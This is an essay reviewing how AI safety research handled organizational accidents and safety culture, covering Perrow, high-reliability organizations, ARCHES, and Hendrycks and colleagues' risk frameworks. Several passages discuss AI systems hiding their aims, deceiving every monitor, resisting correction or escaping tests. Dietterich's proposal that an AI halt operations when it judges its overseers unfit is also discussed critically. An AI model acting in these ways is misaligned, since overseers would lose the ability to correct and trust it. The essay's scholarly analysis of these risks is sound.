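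Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment advisor built on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from accessing patient records, so they relied on treatment guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem with a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. Raji and Dobbe then imply that this led to the shutdown of the Houston program, which cannot be right because the article they cite for the shutdown dates from 2017. The hospital also acted rather well, since it investigated its own purchase and its doctors declined to use a tool they did not trust.

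Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. Four examples picked to fit three headings can't support so strong a claim, and the technology did malfunction in both car crashes. But the crashes do support a narrower claim. In each, a safeguard existed and people did not use it, and research limited to the design of safeguards will miss that kind of fault.

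Raji and Dobbe want researchers to study mistakes in building, testing and maintaining systems, and to derive their list of problems from real cases. They also want people affected by a system to have some way to dissent. Their concerns therefore extend well beyond safety culture to underpaid data labelers, mass collection of face images, and the energy used in training, all of which are possible at a company with an excellent safety culture. Dobbe later turned to system safety, for example in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025).

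### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already used the Uber crash to make a different argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They wrote that later investigations showed the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. The brake was off because engineers feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look worse than competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

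One death has at least four compatible explanations, and they call for different remedies. An engineer might improve the software or the brake, and a manager might discipline the operator. Raji and Dobbe's account suggests changing the culture so that managers carry out the reviews they were supposed to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would change the engineers' incentives, for example through regulation and legal liability.

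Zwetsloot and Dafoe's general objection is to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. Policy then aims to make engineers more careful or users better behaved, although the cause may lie further back, in the incentives and competition that the two researchers call structure. AI can also change the structure. If it helped one state track another's nuclear submarines, the second state might fear losing its power to retaliate and be more inclined to strike first in a crisis, even though no system had malfunctioned and nobody had necessarily misused one.

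They suggest asking whether the risk would have been much lower if a single person had behaved differently. If the cause is structural, it would hardly change. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. The Uber crash does not quite fit, because on their own account an engineer who had insisted on leaving the brake on would probably have saved a life. Perhaps the next engineer would have given in to the same pressure. One way to find out would be to check whether any companies under similar pressure left the brake on. If some did, their culture may have made the difference, and the structure explains less than it seemed to.

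This matters for the objection to superintelligence research because structural explanations can weaken the case for studying safety culture. If competition forces every laboratory to cut corners, there is little point in studying the habits of any one of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't go that far, since they name career pressure inside Uber as well as market pressure outside it. But their recommendations focus on what happens outside individual companies. They want social scientists and historians to join the discussion, and more work on norms and institutions that bind many companies or countries at once.

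The idea spread under the name "structural risk", which *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later explained to a wider audience. Some people who shared the concern resisted it. In the discussion below *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no person or organization was at fault. Another participant thinks the important cases are negligent ones, which nobody intended but somebody should have prevented. Critics of AI companies need a category like this because a company that went ahead despite a clear warning has neither misused its system nor merely suffered from market conditions.

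Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford. He and Zwetsloot also thanked OpenAI for institutional support. At least in this case, the criticism came from within the institutions that had done most to promote concern about superintelligence, which makes it harder to treat critics and superintelligence researchers as separate camps.

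### The organization that uses the system

Dietterich's 2018 note introduced many AI researchers to the five attributes of high-reliability organizations. He starts by observing that human organizations deploy every AI system and that the technology will magnify their errors. He thinks researchers need to view the people and the machine as one unit, and argues that in high-risk uses this unit has to work as a high-reliability organization. He does not object to superintelligence research, which the note does not mention.

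Some of his advice is for designers. An AI system should monitor itself, its human colleagues and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, so that no single model's error decides the outcome. It should also have enough information about its own abilities and those of its operators to pass a problem to whoever can solve it.

Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition by the police in South Wales. In 15 deployments at public events, the system correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3 percent of its alarms were wrong. He can imagine a police force using even this system reliably if people check every alarm and keep the list of warrants up to date, but not an American officer using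 the same technology in a body camera while facing someone who may be armed. The software's safety depends on whether people have time to question its results, which a laboratory test of its accuracy would not show.

His last proposal, which would alarm many alignment researchers, is that AI systems should monitor the human team for complacency, overconfidence and hubris, and have the power to halt operations when they find them. High-reliability organizations do give this power to every member. But corrigibility, in Soares and Fallenstein's sense, requires the machine to defer to people who may want to correct it, and here the machine judges whether those people are fit to continue. That may be harmless if the system can only stop a process, but it seems less so if the system's goals are slightly wrong and it could gain something from a stoppage.

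Dietterich was thinking of more limited machines. He mentions Aegis, the automated defense system on the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. Citing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, he reports that the US Navy afterward adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers.

In all of these examples the organization is the user, such as a police force or a navy, and the laboratory that builds the system hardly appears. His argument becomes a criticism of how AI companies are studied only if development is itself hazardous. That is not obvious for face recognition, where the harm happens on the street. It is much more plausible for a system that might resist correction or escape from a test, because then the hazard begins before release. So the premise of superintelligence, which critics blame for the neglect of laboratories,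 is one of the better reasons for wanting a laboratory to be a high-reliability organization.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned accident theory into a checklist. The user of their framework rates an AI system together with whatever it controls, and the first step follows Perrow. Coupling and complexity determine the risk of a system accident, meaning one that comes from the interaction of parts:

| Coupling | Simple interactions | Moderately complex | Complex |
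|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The user gives two further ratings, one for the energy in the system and one for how far its use exceeds anyone's understanding of it. These indicate how much damage an accident could do and to whom. The user also estimates whether people could intervene before an accident, which depends on how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often anyone checks it, and how easily an operator can correct a fault.

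Williams and Yampolskiy rate Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, as "catastrophic" for system accidents, because conversations on a social network are tightly coupled and hard to predict. They rate its potential for physical damage as low. They conclude that somebody should have read each message before the bot posted it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, they put the greatest possible damage at a few hundred dollars. In a footnote, they acknowledge that a similar robot caught the hair of a person asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They say this happened after they had written the passage, but the newspaper report they cite is from 2015, six years before their paper, which suggests they did not check accident reports before making their estimate.

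At medium risk or above, Williams and Yampolskiy's rule is to reduce complexity around the AI and add centralized control. But centralizing tightens coupling, as Perrow warned, and in their table tighter coupling raises the risk again. They acknowledge that safety measures can backfire in this way, though their table does not show when that will happen.

They discuss the company that owns the system mainly in their advice. They recommend staff training, an ethics committee if bystanders or future generations could suffer serious damage, and outside experts and strict isolation if the system might approach human-level abilities. But the framework has no rating for what a company rewards or who may stop a launch. Two companies with the same product and the same monitoring would get the same score, even if one punished employees who reported faults.

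### Reliable organizations in a work on extinction

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, write about human extinction throughout, so their work is the closest of the group to Bostrom's. But they start from "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence, meaning an AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. They argue that an AI might be deadly without surpassing people in nearly every field, if it could copy itself fast enough or manipulate whole nations.

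They then ask how anyone could make the mistake of deploying a prepotent AI that humans would not survive, and they sort the possibilities with questions about the developers. Was a single team responsible for the system? If so, did the team fail to see that the system was, or would become, unstoppable? Did it fail to see that the system was misaligned? If it saw both, did the system get out against the team's wishes, through theft or accident? If not, the team released it on purpose.

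Each question is about what people knew, intended or coordinated. Critch and Krueger distinguish three groups of developers: those who lack information about a system after its release, those who have it but pay too little attention, and those who pay attention but still cannot work out the danger. This classification would separate two failures in the Chernobyl case. The staff lacked information about the Leningrad accident, while people who knew about the shutdown rods did not act on that knowledge.

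But the remedy Critch and Krueger propose for unrecognized prepotence is "a rigorous scientific theory" for recognizing it. Such a theory would help developers who pay attention and cannot work out the danger, but it would do little for those who already have the information and ignore it. The rest of the work repeats this mismatch on a larger scale, moving from a largely organizational account of the danger to 29 directions for technical research. Twelve of these concern one human stakeholder and one AI system, eight concern one stakeholder and several systems, and only nine involve more than one stakeholder. A whole institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough to be modeled as a single person, but they leave open when that is a fair description. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had made a similar simplification when they treated each team in their race as one player.

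One of the nine comes close to safety culture. A member of the committee overseeing a powerful AI who begins to suspect that it is misaligned may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because if the committee votes her down and the AI finds out, it might make a later shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger suggest ways to keep the committee's discussions private and to build systems that disregard private information they come across. Accident researchers commonly study fear of speaking up, but the employees they study usually fear their boss rather than the system they oversee.

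Critch and Krueger also draw on research about organizations. Citing Dietterich and the Berkeley studies, they recommend high-reliability organizations as a source of lessons for overseeing AI, and add electricity suppliers and a large California fire department to the usual examples. They report that Perrow did not regard the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, but blamed them on serious managerial failures that were not inevitable, which makes him less fatalistic about management than his theory suggests. They also argue that several institutions should share the oversight of powerful systems, since each could object to risks that only another was willing to take, but warn that shared oversight can produce groupthink and leave nobody feeling responsible.

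Critch and Krueger do not expect good organization to make a prepotent AI acceptable. The best organizations have run hazardous systems for decades, but a prepotent AI would have to remain safe indefinitely, and they think the attempt would be an unnecessary risk when people could build useful systems that are not prepotent. They also hope that someone will one day turn the theory of reliable organizations into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to AI. This hope is natural for computer scientists, but it treats the organization mainly as a model for designing machines.

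### What the available counts show

The descriptive claim, that research on superintelligence paid little attention to organizations, calls for a count. The works from this period allow a crude one, because their authors sorted problems, risks and incidents into categories:

| Source | What the authors sorted | Number | Room for the developer's organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Research problems about accidents | 5 | None |
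| Critch and Krueger | Direct routes to deploying an unsurvivable AI | 5 | All 5 depend on the developers' knowledge, intentions or coordination |
| Critch and Krueger | Technical research directions | 29 | 20 assume a single human stakeholder |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Reported AI incidents | 92 | None; 8 involved some malicious intent |

Critch and Krueger also observed that much of the technical work people cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk concerned one human and one system. Together with the table, this suggests that researchers discussed organizations more when describing how things might go wrong than when planning research. That would also fit the early superintelligence literature, in which MIRI described an adequate project and then worked on other problems.

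The incident figures depend heavily on the categories used. Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in fewer than one in ten cases in a public database, including three in which social media users or creators manipulated an AI and two in which hackers attacked one. They treat the other 84 as accidents. They describe an earlier scheme that separates accidental from negligent failures but do not apply it to the database, so a company that ignored a warning and one that was unlucky are counted together. They also say that their conclusion holds only if the reported incidents are representative.

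A count of published papers has a similar weakness. If a reviewer sorts papers into robustness, interpretability and oversight, a study of how laboratories report near misses fits none of these categories, so the reviewer counts zero such studies because of the categories chosen. A search limited to AI conferences would also miss such a study if it appeared in a management journal. Papers are a poor guide to practice as well, because a company may investigate its own mistakes carefully without publishing anything about them.

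The field's scope has also widened, and by 2025 a review of AI safety could treat accident research as part of its background. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), cites *Concrete Problems* and Raji and Dobbe's reply alongside work on aviation safety, hospital safety, and the dispute between normal accident theory and high-reliability research. These citations do not show how many AI safety researchers had read any of the accident research.

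### The premise or the habits of machine learning

*Concrete Problems* is evidence against the causal claim, which blames the premise of superintelligence for the neglect. The neglect could instead come from how machine-learning researchers are trained and rewarded. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they proposed experiments for each one. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. A graduate student can do this in a few months and compare the result with other people's, but nobody can rerun a company's launch decision repeatedly with different managers. A researcher who picks problems by this standard will therefore leave out organizations, whatever she believes about superintelligence.

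The habit seems to extend beyond safety. In their preface, Critch and Krueger attribute the shortage of technical writing on existential risk partly to computer scientists having no tradition of discussing the possible harms of their work in print. They quote a 2018 proposal by a group of computing researchers that peer reviewers should demand such a discussion. Raji and Dobbe similarly complain that few studies in control theory, computer security and safety assurance, as well as AI, had based their list of problems on real deployments and disasters. These fields had no particular interest in superintelligence, so their neglect of real cases would be good evidence for the rival explanation, but Raji and Dobbe assert it in a short workshop paper and give no counts.

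*Concrete Problems* is an imperfect comparison, however. It acknowledges that MIRI had studied some of the same problems, and it covers topics chosen for their expected usefulness against long-term as well as short-term risks. The premise may have shaped the list of topics even though it is absent from the argument. Work on adversarial examples is a better comparison. Researchers in that area change an image so slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, that people do not notice, and a classifier then mislabels it. Plenty of this research has nothing to do with superintelligence, yet the researchers still study the model's features and seldom the people who decided to rely on the classifier.

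ARCHES takes extinction seriously and still draws on research about reliable organizations, so concern about extinction does not prevent anyone from using that research. But ARCHES also drops superintelligence as its starting point, and a critic could say that this is what allowed it to consider organizations. The paper's stated reasons, however, are that the concept demands more abilities than a dangerous system needs and that Bostrom's arguments rely on the AI behaving roughly like a rational agent.

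On this evidence, the habits of technical research explain the initial omission better than the premise does. MIRI's researchers were not typical machine-learning researchers, but they also preferred problems they could state formally. The premise matters more once somebody has noticed the omission. Yudkowsky put technical work first because he thought a few careful projects could not stop everyone else. That reasoning depends on the premise, and no benchmark or conference policy would change it. In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI aimed his criticism more directly at people with this view.

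If habit is the main cause, giving up talk of superintelligence would not by itself lead researchers to study laboratories. They would probably write about the robustness of smaller models instead. Changing that would take journals willing to publish case studies, people trained in accident research, and companies willing to give them access.

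## Systems safety enters existential-risk research, 2022–2024

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave, proposed an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted machine-learning researchers to keep working on small problems with measurable results, as their field already did, and to avoid making systems more capable in the name of safety. They also wanted researchers to treat AI safety as a problem about a whole sociotechnical system, because preventing a catastrophe takes better incentives, protocols and safety culture as well as technical work.

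Hendrycks and Woodside, who feared an existential catastrophe, made the same descriptive claim as the critics. They divided existing safety research into mathematical work on hypothetical future systems and experimental work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They wrote that neither seriously emphasized sociotechnical factors and that safety culture was "highly underemphasized". They gave no counts, so this is an informed impression. But they worked in the field, and their criticism covered the experimenters as well as the theorists, which fits the view that the neglect has more to do with technical habits than with the premise of superintelligence.

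### The case against short causal chains

AI safety researchers often ask how a project directly reduces existential risk. They favor answers with few steps, such as that a tool detects hidden goals, so the developer will notice them and not release the system. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the question well meant but too strict. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) made the argument more formally, drawing on Leveson and Perrow. In a complex system, many interacting factors contribute to a failure, so looking for one root cause leaves most of them out. Some factors make many kinds of failure more likely without determining any particular one. Researchers who must show a short path from their work to a specific failure will neglect those factors.

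Nobody can prove that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer or that climate change caused a given hurricane, but it still makes sense to reduce smoking and climate change. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that nobody could run a randomized trial on existential risk, since nobody could make observations after a catastrophe. They proposed relying instead on factors that had proved useful in other hazardous industries.

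However, the comparison with smoking makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers know that smoking causes cancer because they compared large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers, but research on high-reliability organizations mostly lacks a comparison group, as Roberts concedes. To support the importance of safety culture, Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's opinion that it is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". They cite a workshop presentation, which gives the reader an experienced engineer's judgment without the evidence behind it.

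Relaxing the test to count indirect effects also has a drawback, because almost any project can claim some. Hendrycks and Woodside saw this and warned that research less closely connected to its goal may drift away from it, especially if the researchers never cared much about the goal. They proposed that researchers and funders who did care monitor the field.

### Risk as a product, and reliability in nines

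The basic equation in Hendrycks and Mazeika comes from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is how much people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The multiplication signs only mean that the three interact. To lower the risk from a chemical leak, a company can reduce the hazard by switching to milder chemicals, the exposure by building the plant far from any town, or the vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing.

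AI safety research fits into the same equation. Alignment makes the system less hazardous. Monitoring, including the search for hidden functions and malicious use, reduces exposure. Robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. A fourth area, systemic safety, addresses all three terms by improving the conditions in which people build and use AI. The equation also covers "systemic" hazards, which arise from management or safety culture rather than from the machine. Neither MIRI's agenda nor *Concrete Problems* had formally included the organization in this way.

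A longer version of the equation divides the product by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a powerful system, their ability to cope may be zero, and the paper concludes that the risk is then infinite. The equation then no longer helps anyone choose between precautions, because a precaution that halves the probability of the disaster still leaves the risk infinite.

The measure of reliability is more useful. If something succeeds with probability p, it has

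k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability. A success rate of 90 percent gives one nine, 99 percent gives two, and 99.99 percent gives four, so each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 percent in every year. That is two nines, and humanity can expect to last about 100 years. A third nine extends this to 1,000 years and a fourth to 10,000. With an ordinary product, another nine eventually costs more than it is worth. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that for a permanent loss no level of reliability is good enough to stop at, since each nine multiplies the expected future by ten.

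This way of thinking rules out relying on a single perfect design. In an appendix, the same paper criticizes researchers who treat safe human-level AI as a mathematics puzzle in which only zero risk is acceptable, arguing that nobody who runs a hazardous technology ever reaches zero risk. It recommends steering development in a safer direction from the start, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development.

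Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, so the criticism that MIRI demanded perfection is a little unfair. The nines are also difficult to apply here, because estimating them requires failures to count. An airline can find out whether it has moved from five nines to six, but a laboratory cannot observe whether it has moved from two to three against a catastrophe that has never happened.

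### Systemic factors and the three scopes

Hendrycks and Mazeika list the factors that affect safety without being failures themselves:

- Safety culture, which they define as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety.
- The cost of safety features. Designers include more of them when they are cheap.
- Design principles such as redundancy, loose coupling and separation of duties, under which no single agent can control or misuse the system alone.
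- Monitoring, inspection and maintenance. Bad monitoring tools cause alarm fatigue, where operators have heard so many false alarms that they ignore a real one.
- The safety team's resources, including whether the team exists, how many people it has, and how much computing power it gets.
- The incentives of the field, such as whether anyone earns credit for making a system safer but no more capable.
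- "Leadership epistemics", meaning how aware and prudent the leaders are.
- Pressure to produce and to compete, which leads teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs.
- Social pressure, rules and regulations, which often address a failure only after it has happened.

The list has separate entries for culture, incentives and rules, which avoids the common mistake of calling all of them culture. It does not include estimates of how much any of them matters or how a change in one affects the others.

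The paper also sorts risks into three scopes. AI system risks concern whether an individual system operates safely, for example when it meets an anomaly or an attacker. Operational risks concern whether an organization can operate the system safely during deployment, and include alarm fatigue, theft of the model and a lack of safety culture. Institutional and societal risks, such as an arms race, concern whether governments and other powerful institutions act prudently. The critics would want operational risks to cover a company's conduct, but the words "during deployment" leave out development, which Dietterich's note had also left out.

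The research program that follows is almost entirely technical. It contains twelve problems, such as adversarial robustness. Three come under systemic safety: machine learning for defending computer networks, machine learning for improving political leaders' decisions, and cooperative AI. None concerns how a company decides to release a model, or what happens to an employee who objects. Critch and Krueger had also described the danger in largely organizational terms and then listed technical projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika's technical focus is understandable, since they were writing for people who run experiments on models and they place policy work outside their scope. They also observe that researchers are more likely to neglect a problem if most of them lack the skills for it, which offers an explanation for the pattern.

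In these texts, safety culture comes to mean largely a research field's respect for safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers can improve it by producing good datasets and benchmarks, which make safety a normal thing to work on. Many machine-learning researchers rolled their eyes at any mention of alignment, which Hendrycks and Woodside took as a sign of a deficient safety culture. The IAEA's definition, by contrast, required safety culture of the organization that ran the plant. A company could lack that kind of culture and sideline the tester who holds up a launch, even if it employed hundreds of people who take extinction seriously.

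### Fifteen questions for researchers

To help researchers apply these ideas in daily practice, the paper provides an "x-risk sheet", a 15-item questionnaire they can fill in and attach to their own papers. One item covers the work's direct effects on particular hazards. The next covers diffuse effects, and its instructions list safety culture, incident reports, whistleblowers, audits, the study of near misses and most of the other habits of high-reliability organizations. Other items cover whether the work also makes AI more capable and how it might backfire.

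Another item is whether the method depends on human reliability. The explanation cites "Gilb's law", that "any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable". This is in tension with the Berkeley research on reliable crews that the sheet also draws on. One could reconcile the two by saying that an organization should not depend on any single person, but the sheet does not do so.

Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the sheet for five existing papers. Four of the five sheets list safety culture among the things the research improves. One of these covers a method for training image classifiers to resist manipulation, which is credited with creating a metric. Another covers a set of theorems about when optimal agents seek power. These papers may well have made safety research more respectable, but Hendrycks and Mazeika name no organization that behaved differently because of them. The worry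 about relaxing the causal test seems justified here, because researchers can easily list safety culture as a benefit and nobody has to check the claim.

### Organizational risk as one of four categories

A year later organizations got far more room, in a paper for general readers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the risks by cause:

| Category | Kind of cause | Example |
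|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Companies release unsafe systems to keep up with rivals |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A company leaks a dangerous system, or suppresses its employees' concerns |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system pursues a flawed goal and appears to be under control when it is not |

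Organizational risks fill about nine pages, as many as rogue AIs. But dividing the risks into categories has drawbacks. If a competitor's upcoming launch leads managers to ignore a warning that their model is hiding its aims, the case belongs in three rows of the table. The label "accidental" also doesn't suit suppressing concerns, which people do deliberately. The paper briefly discusses how the categories connect, but a reader who remembers only the table could conclude that a rogue AI has nothing to do with the company's failure to notice it.

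The historical cases support the claim that disasters can happen without competitors or malicious actors. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded about 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people after a procedural failure and poor maintenance. At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. These cases do not establish that disasters can happen without pressure, however, since the paper says that keeping up the pace of launches had come to take priority over safety at NASA.

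Hendrycks and colleagues are careless with some of the history. Their first account of Chernobyl blames an inadequately prepared night shift and cites the IAEA's 1992 report, even though that report had moved much of the blame to designers and regulators. They mention the reactor's flaws only in a later passage. They also repeat, as an example of poor safety culture, a former launch officer's statement that the US Air Force once set the unlock codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. The article they cite is about the Air Force's denial, which they do not mention.

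Only one of the accidents they cite happened inside an AI company. While tidying up code, OpenAI researchers reversed the sign of the reward for a language model they were training to be helpful. The model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The harm was trivial, but the case is a better guide to accidents at AI laboratories than a shuttle launch is, because the mistake was ordinary and the process ran unattended.

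Hendrycks and colleagues make up for the shortage of cases with a fictional one. A company's chief risk officer, hired only to satisfy a regulation, warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives reply that their competitors do less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. A hacker then tries and fails to attack a bank with the model, and the company patches that one weakness. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive answers that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, an agreement forbids public criticism, and a more agreeable successor approves the plans. Terrorists later use the new model to steal government secrets, although nobody at the company wanted a disaster and every formal step took place.

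The recommendations include:

- Outside "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses before release.
- An affirmative argument for safety before training as well as before deployment, with predictions of what the system will be able to do and evidence that the company makes decisions soundly.
- Release in stages, so that the company can fix faults while few people use the system.
- A chief risk officer who reviews major decisions, and an internal audit team that reports to the board.
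- Plans for responding to incidents, and an internal board that reviews research before publication.
- Information security strong enough for the value of the models, which may eventually mean matching the best government agencies.
- At least 30 percent of research scientists working on safety.

The paper's recommendations are mostly procedures and governance measures, which a company can simply decide to adopt. The company in the paper's own story already has a chief risk officer, which shows the limits of such measures. The recommendations would have that officer review decisions but not veto them. The paper also warns against "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety or presents capabilities work as safety work, and it seems to anticipate that some of its own advice would be used this way.

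### Safeguards that fail together

Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defense makes up for weaknesses in the others. Their layers are safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency. This works best if the layers' weaknesses are unrelated, but safety culture is unlikely to behave like a separate layer because it affects the weaknesses in all the others. Before a deadline, for example, the same company may give its red team less time, leave alerts unread, and ask one engineer to do two jobs.

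An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1 percent, which is three nines of reliability. Now suppose that the organization is in poor condition 5 percent of the time, and that each safeguard then fails 50 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail is

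0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.0072,

or about 0.72 percent. An auditor who tested each safeguard separately would find an average failure rate of 12 percent. Treating the three as independent, she would predict a joint failure rate of 0.12³, or about 0.17 percent, which is less than a quarter of the true figure. About 87 percent of the joint failures happen during the bad 5 percent of the time.

More safeguards help less than she would expect:

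| Safeguards | Joint failure she predicts | Actual joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 0.72% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.32% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.16% |

When the organization is in good condition, each new safeguard cuts failures tenfold. When it is in poor condition, each one only halves them, so a tenfold cut takes more than three new safeguards. With three safeguards in place, reducing the time spent in poor condition from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower joint failure to 0.22 percent, a larger improvement than adding a fourth safeguard.

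The calculation is a reason to pay attention to shared causes of failure, but it doesn't show that the shared cause is the organization. A model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive all of them. Someone worried about superintelligence could replace "the organization is in poor condition" with "the model is hiding its aims" and get the same table. Better management might then do little to change the numbers. Which explanation fits a real company is an empirical question. Under either one, a company that tests its safeguards one at a time will overestimate how well they work together.

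### Readers' objections

The essays on Pragmatic AI Safety drew useful criticism from commenters. Hendrycks and Woodside had argued that the research community should diversify its efforts, as investors do, because a community that puts everything into one option fails if that option fails. One commenter rejected the analogy because investors accept a lower expected return to reduce variance. People trying to prevent extinction, the commenter argued, should want the lowest probability of extinction and have no reason to accept a higher one to reduce variance. The commenter thought they should consider what each person is good at and how quickly extra people in a field stop adding much, but still favored some variety because it teaches researchers which approaches work.

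This objection defeats the analogy but not necessarily the conclusion, because Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that the factors multiply. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is the chance that somebody finds a technical solution, say 20 percent, times the chance that the leading company uses it, say 10 percent. The product is 2 percent. Raising the first chance by 20 points brings it to 4 percent, while raising the second by 20 points brings it to 6 percent. Effort therefore does more good when spent on the neglected factor, regardless of variance. But this assumes that a 20-point increase takes the same effort for either factor. The commenter pointed out that alignment research might reduce the risk only once it is mature, in which case spreading people thinly could leave every field unfinished.

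Another reader disputed the claim that breaking a complex system into parts distorts it. Epidemiologists break epidemics into parts and still model them usefully, with equations that allow for feedback. The reader also noted that the essays themselves divided the problem into lists of separate considerations. That criticism is fair, and it applies to the list of systemic factors too.

A third set of doubts concerned whether systems theory applies at all. One reader pointed out that engineers developed it for technology less capable than the people overseeing it, and that its hierarchies of control assume each level can constrain the one below. The same reader asked how an iterative method could work if the first serious error killed everyone, and who would enforce a safety culture when a competitor could gain by going without one. *Complex systems are hard to control* argues that even for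 present systems, standard engineering methods do not address the ways neural networks adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept such doubts, writing that the practices of high-reliability organizations are no panacea and that AI companies will have to go beyond them.

### Uptake in research and teaching

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks (2022)*, which came out in the same month, includes a completed x-risk sheet. Under diffuse effects, the sheet lists better decision making, epistemics and collective intelligence, on the grounds that these would make conflict less likely and so slow the weaponization of AI. This causal chain is long, which the sheet's format allows. But Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so the example shows little about whether other researchers found the sheet worth filling in.

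Hendrycks also turned these ideas into a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, with a shorter version as a free online course. In its discussion of complex systems, the book teaches students that AI safety is not a mathematical puzzle that somebody can solve once and for all. Students who start with this book will learn about organizational accidents early, unlike those who started with MIRI's agenda.

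The effect on research seems smaller. These texts made it respectable for people who fear human extinction to cite poor safety culture as a cause of that risk, and they included safety culture in an equation, a list and a table, but they did not study it. Neither of the two papers examines an AI company from the inside, compares a careful laboratory with a careless one, or traces a warning from the person who raised it to the person who decided how to respond. The benchmarks they recommend would not have produced such studies, because benchmarks measure models rather than organizations.

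They also offer little help with measurement. They come closest when describing an ideal future, in which Hendrycks and colleagues expect few notable small-scale failures and take this as a sign of a strong safety culture. High-reliability organizations would be suspicious of such a record, because it may only mean that people have stopped looking for failures.

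## Whether safety engineering carries over to superintelligence

On 14 March 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other branches of engineering. Achiam, who counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, thought that group had rejected those practices wholesale. He called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. He wanted developers to search for hazards, rank them, and write up the analysis so that others could follow it.

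In 2022 Achiam made a more specific request, that somebody "sit down and actually write a damn specification", by which he meant hundreds of pages describing, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable. In April 2023 he added a reason. He expected companies to hand power to AI because there was market demand for systems that make complicated decisions with little supervision, whereas many safety researchers imagine an AI that seizes power by force or stealth. Developers would then need detailed answers for each field, such as how a system can make financial decisions without risking a wipeout, or how much computing power it may assign to its own retraining.

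"Wholesale" is too strong, since Critch and Krueger had recommended high-reliability organizations as a model the year before. The charge also covers both machine design, such as writing specifications, and ways of running an organization, such as reporting near misses. Specifications might be useless for a superintelligence even if near-miss reporting still worked.

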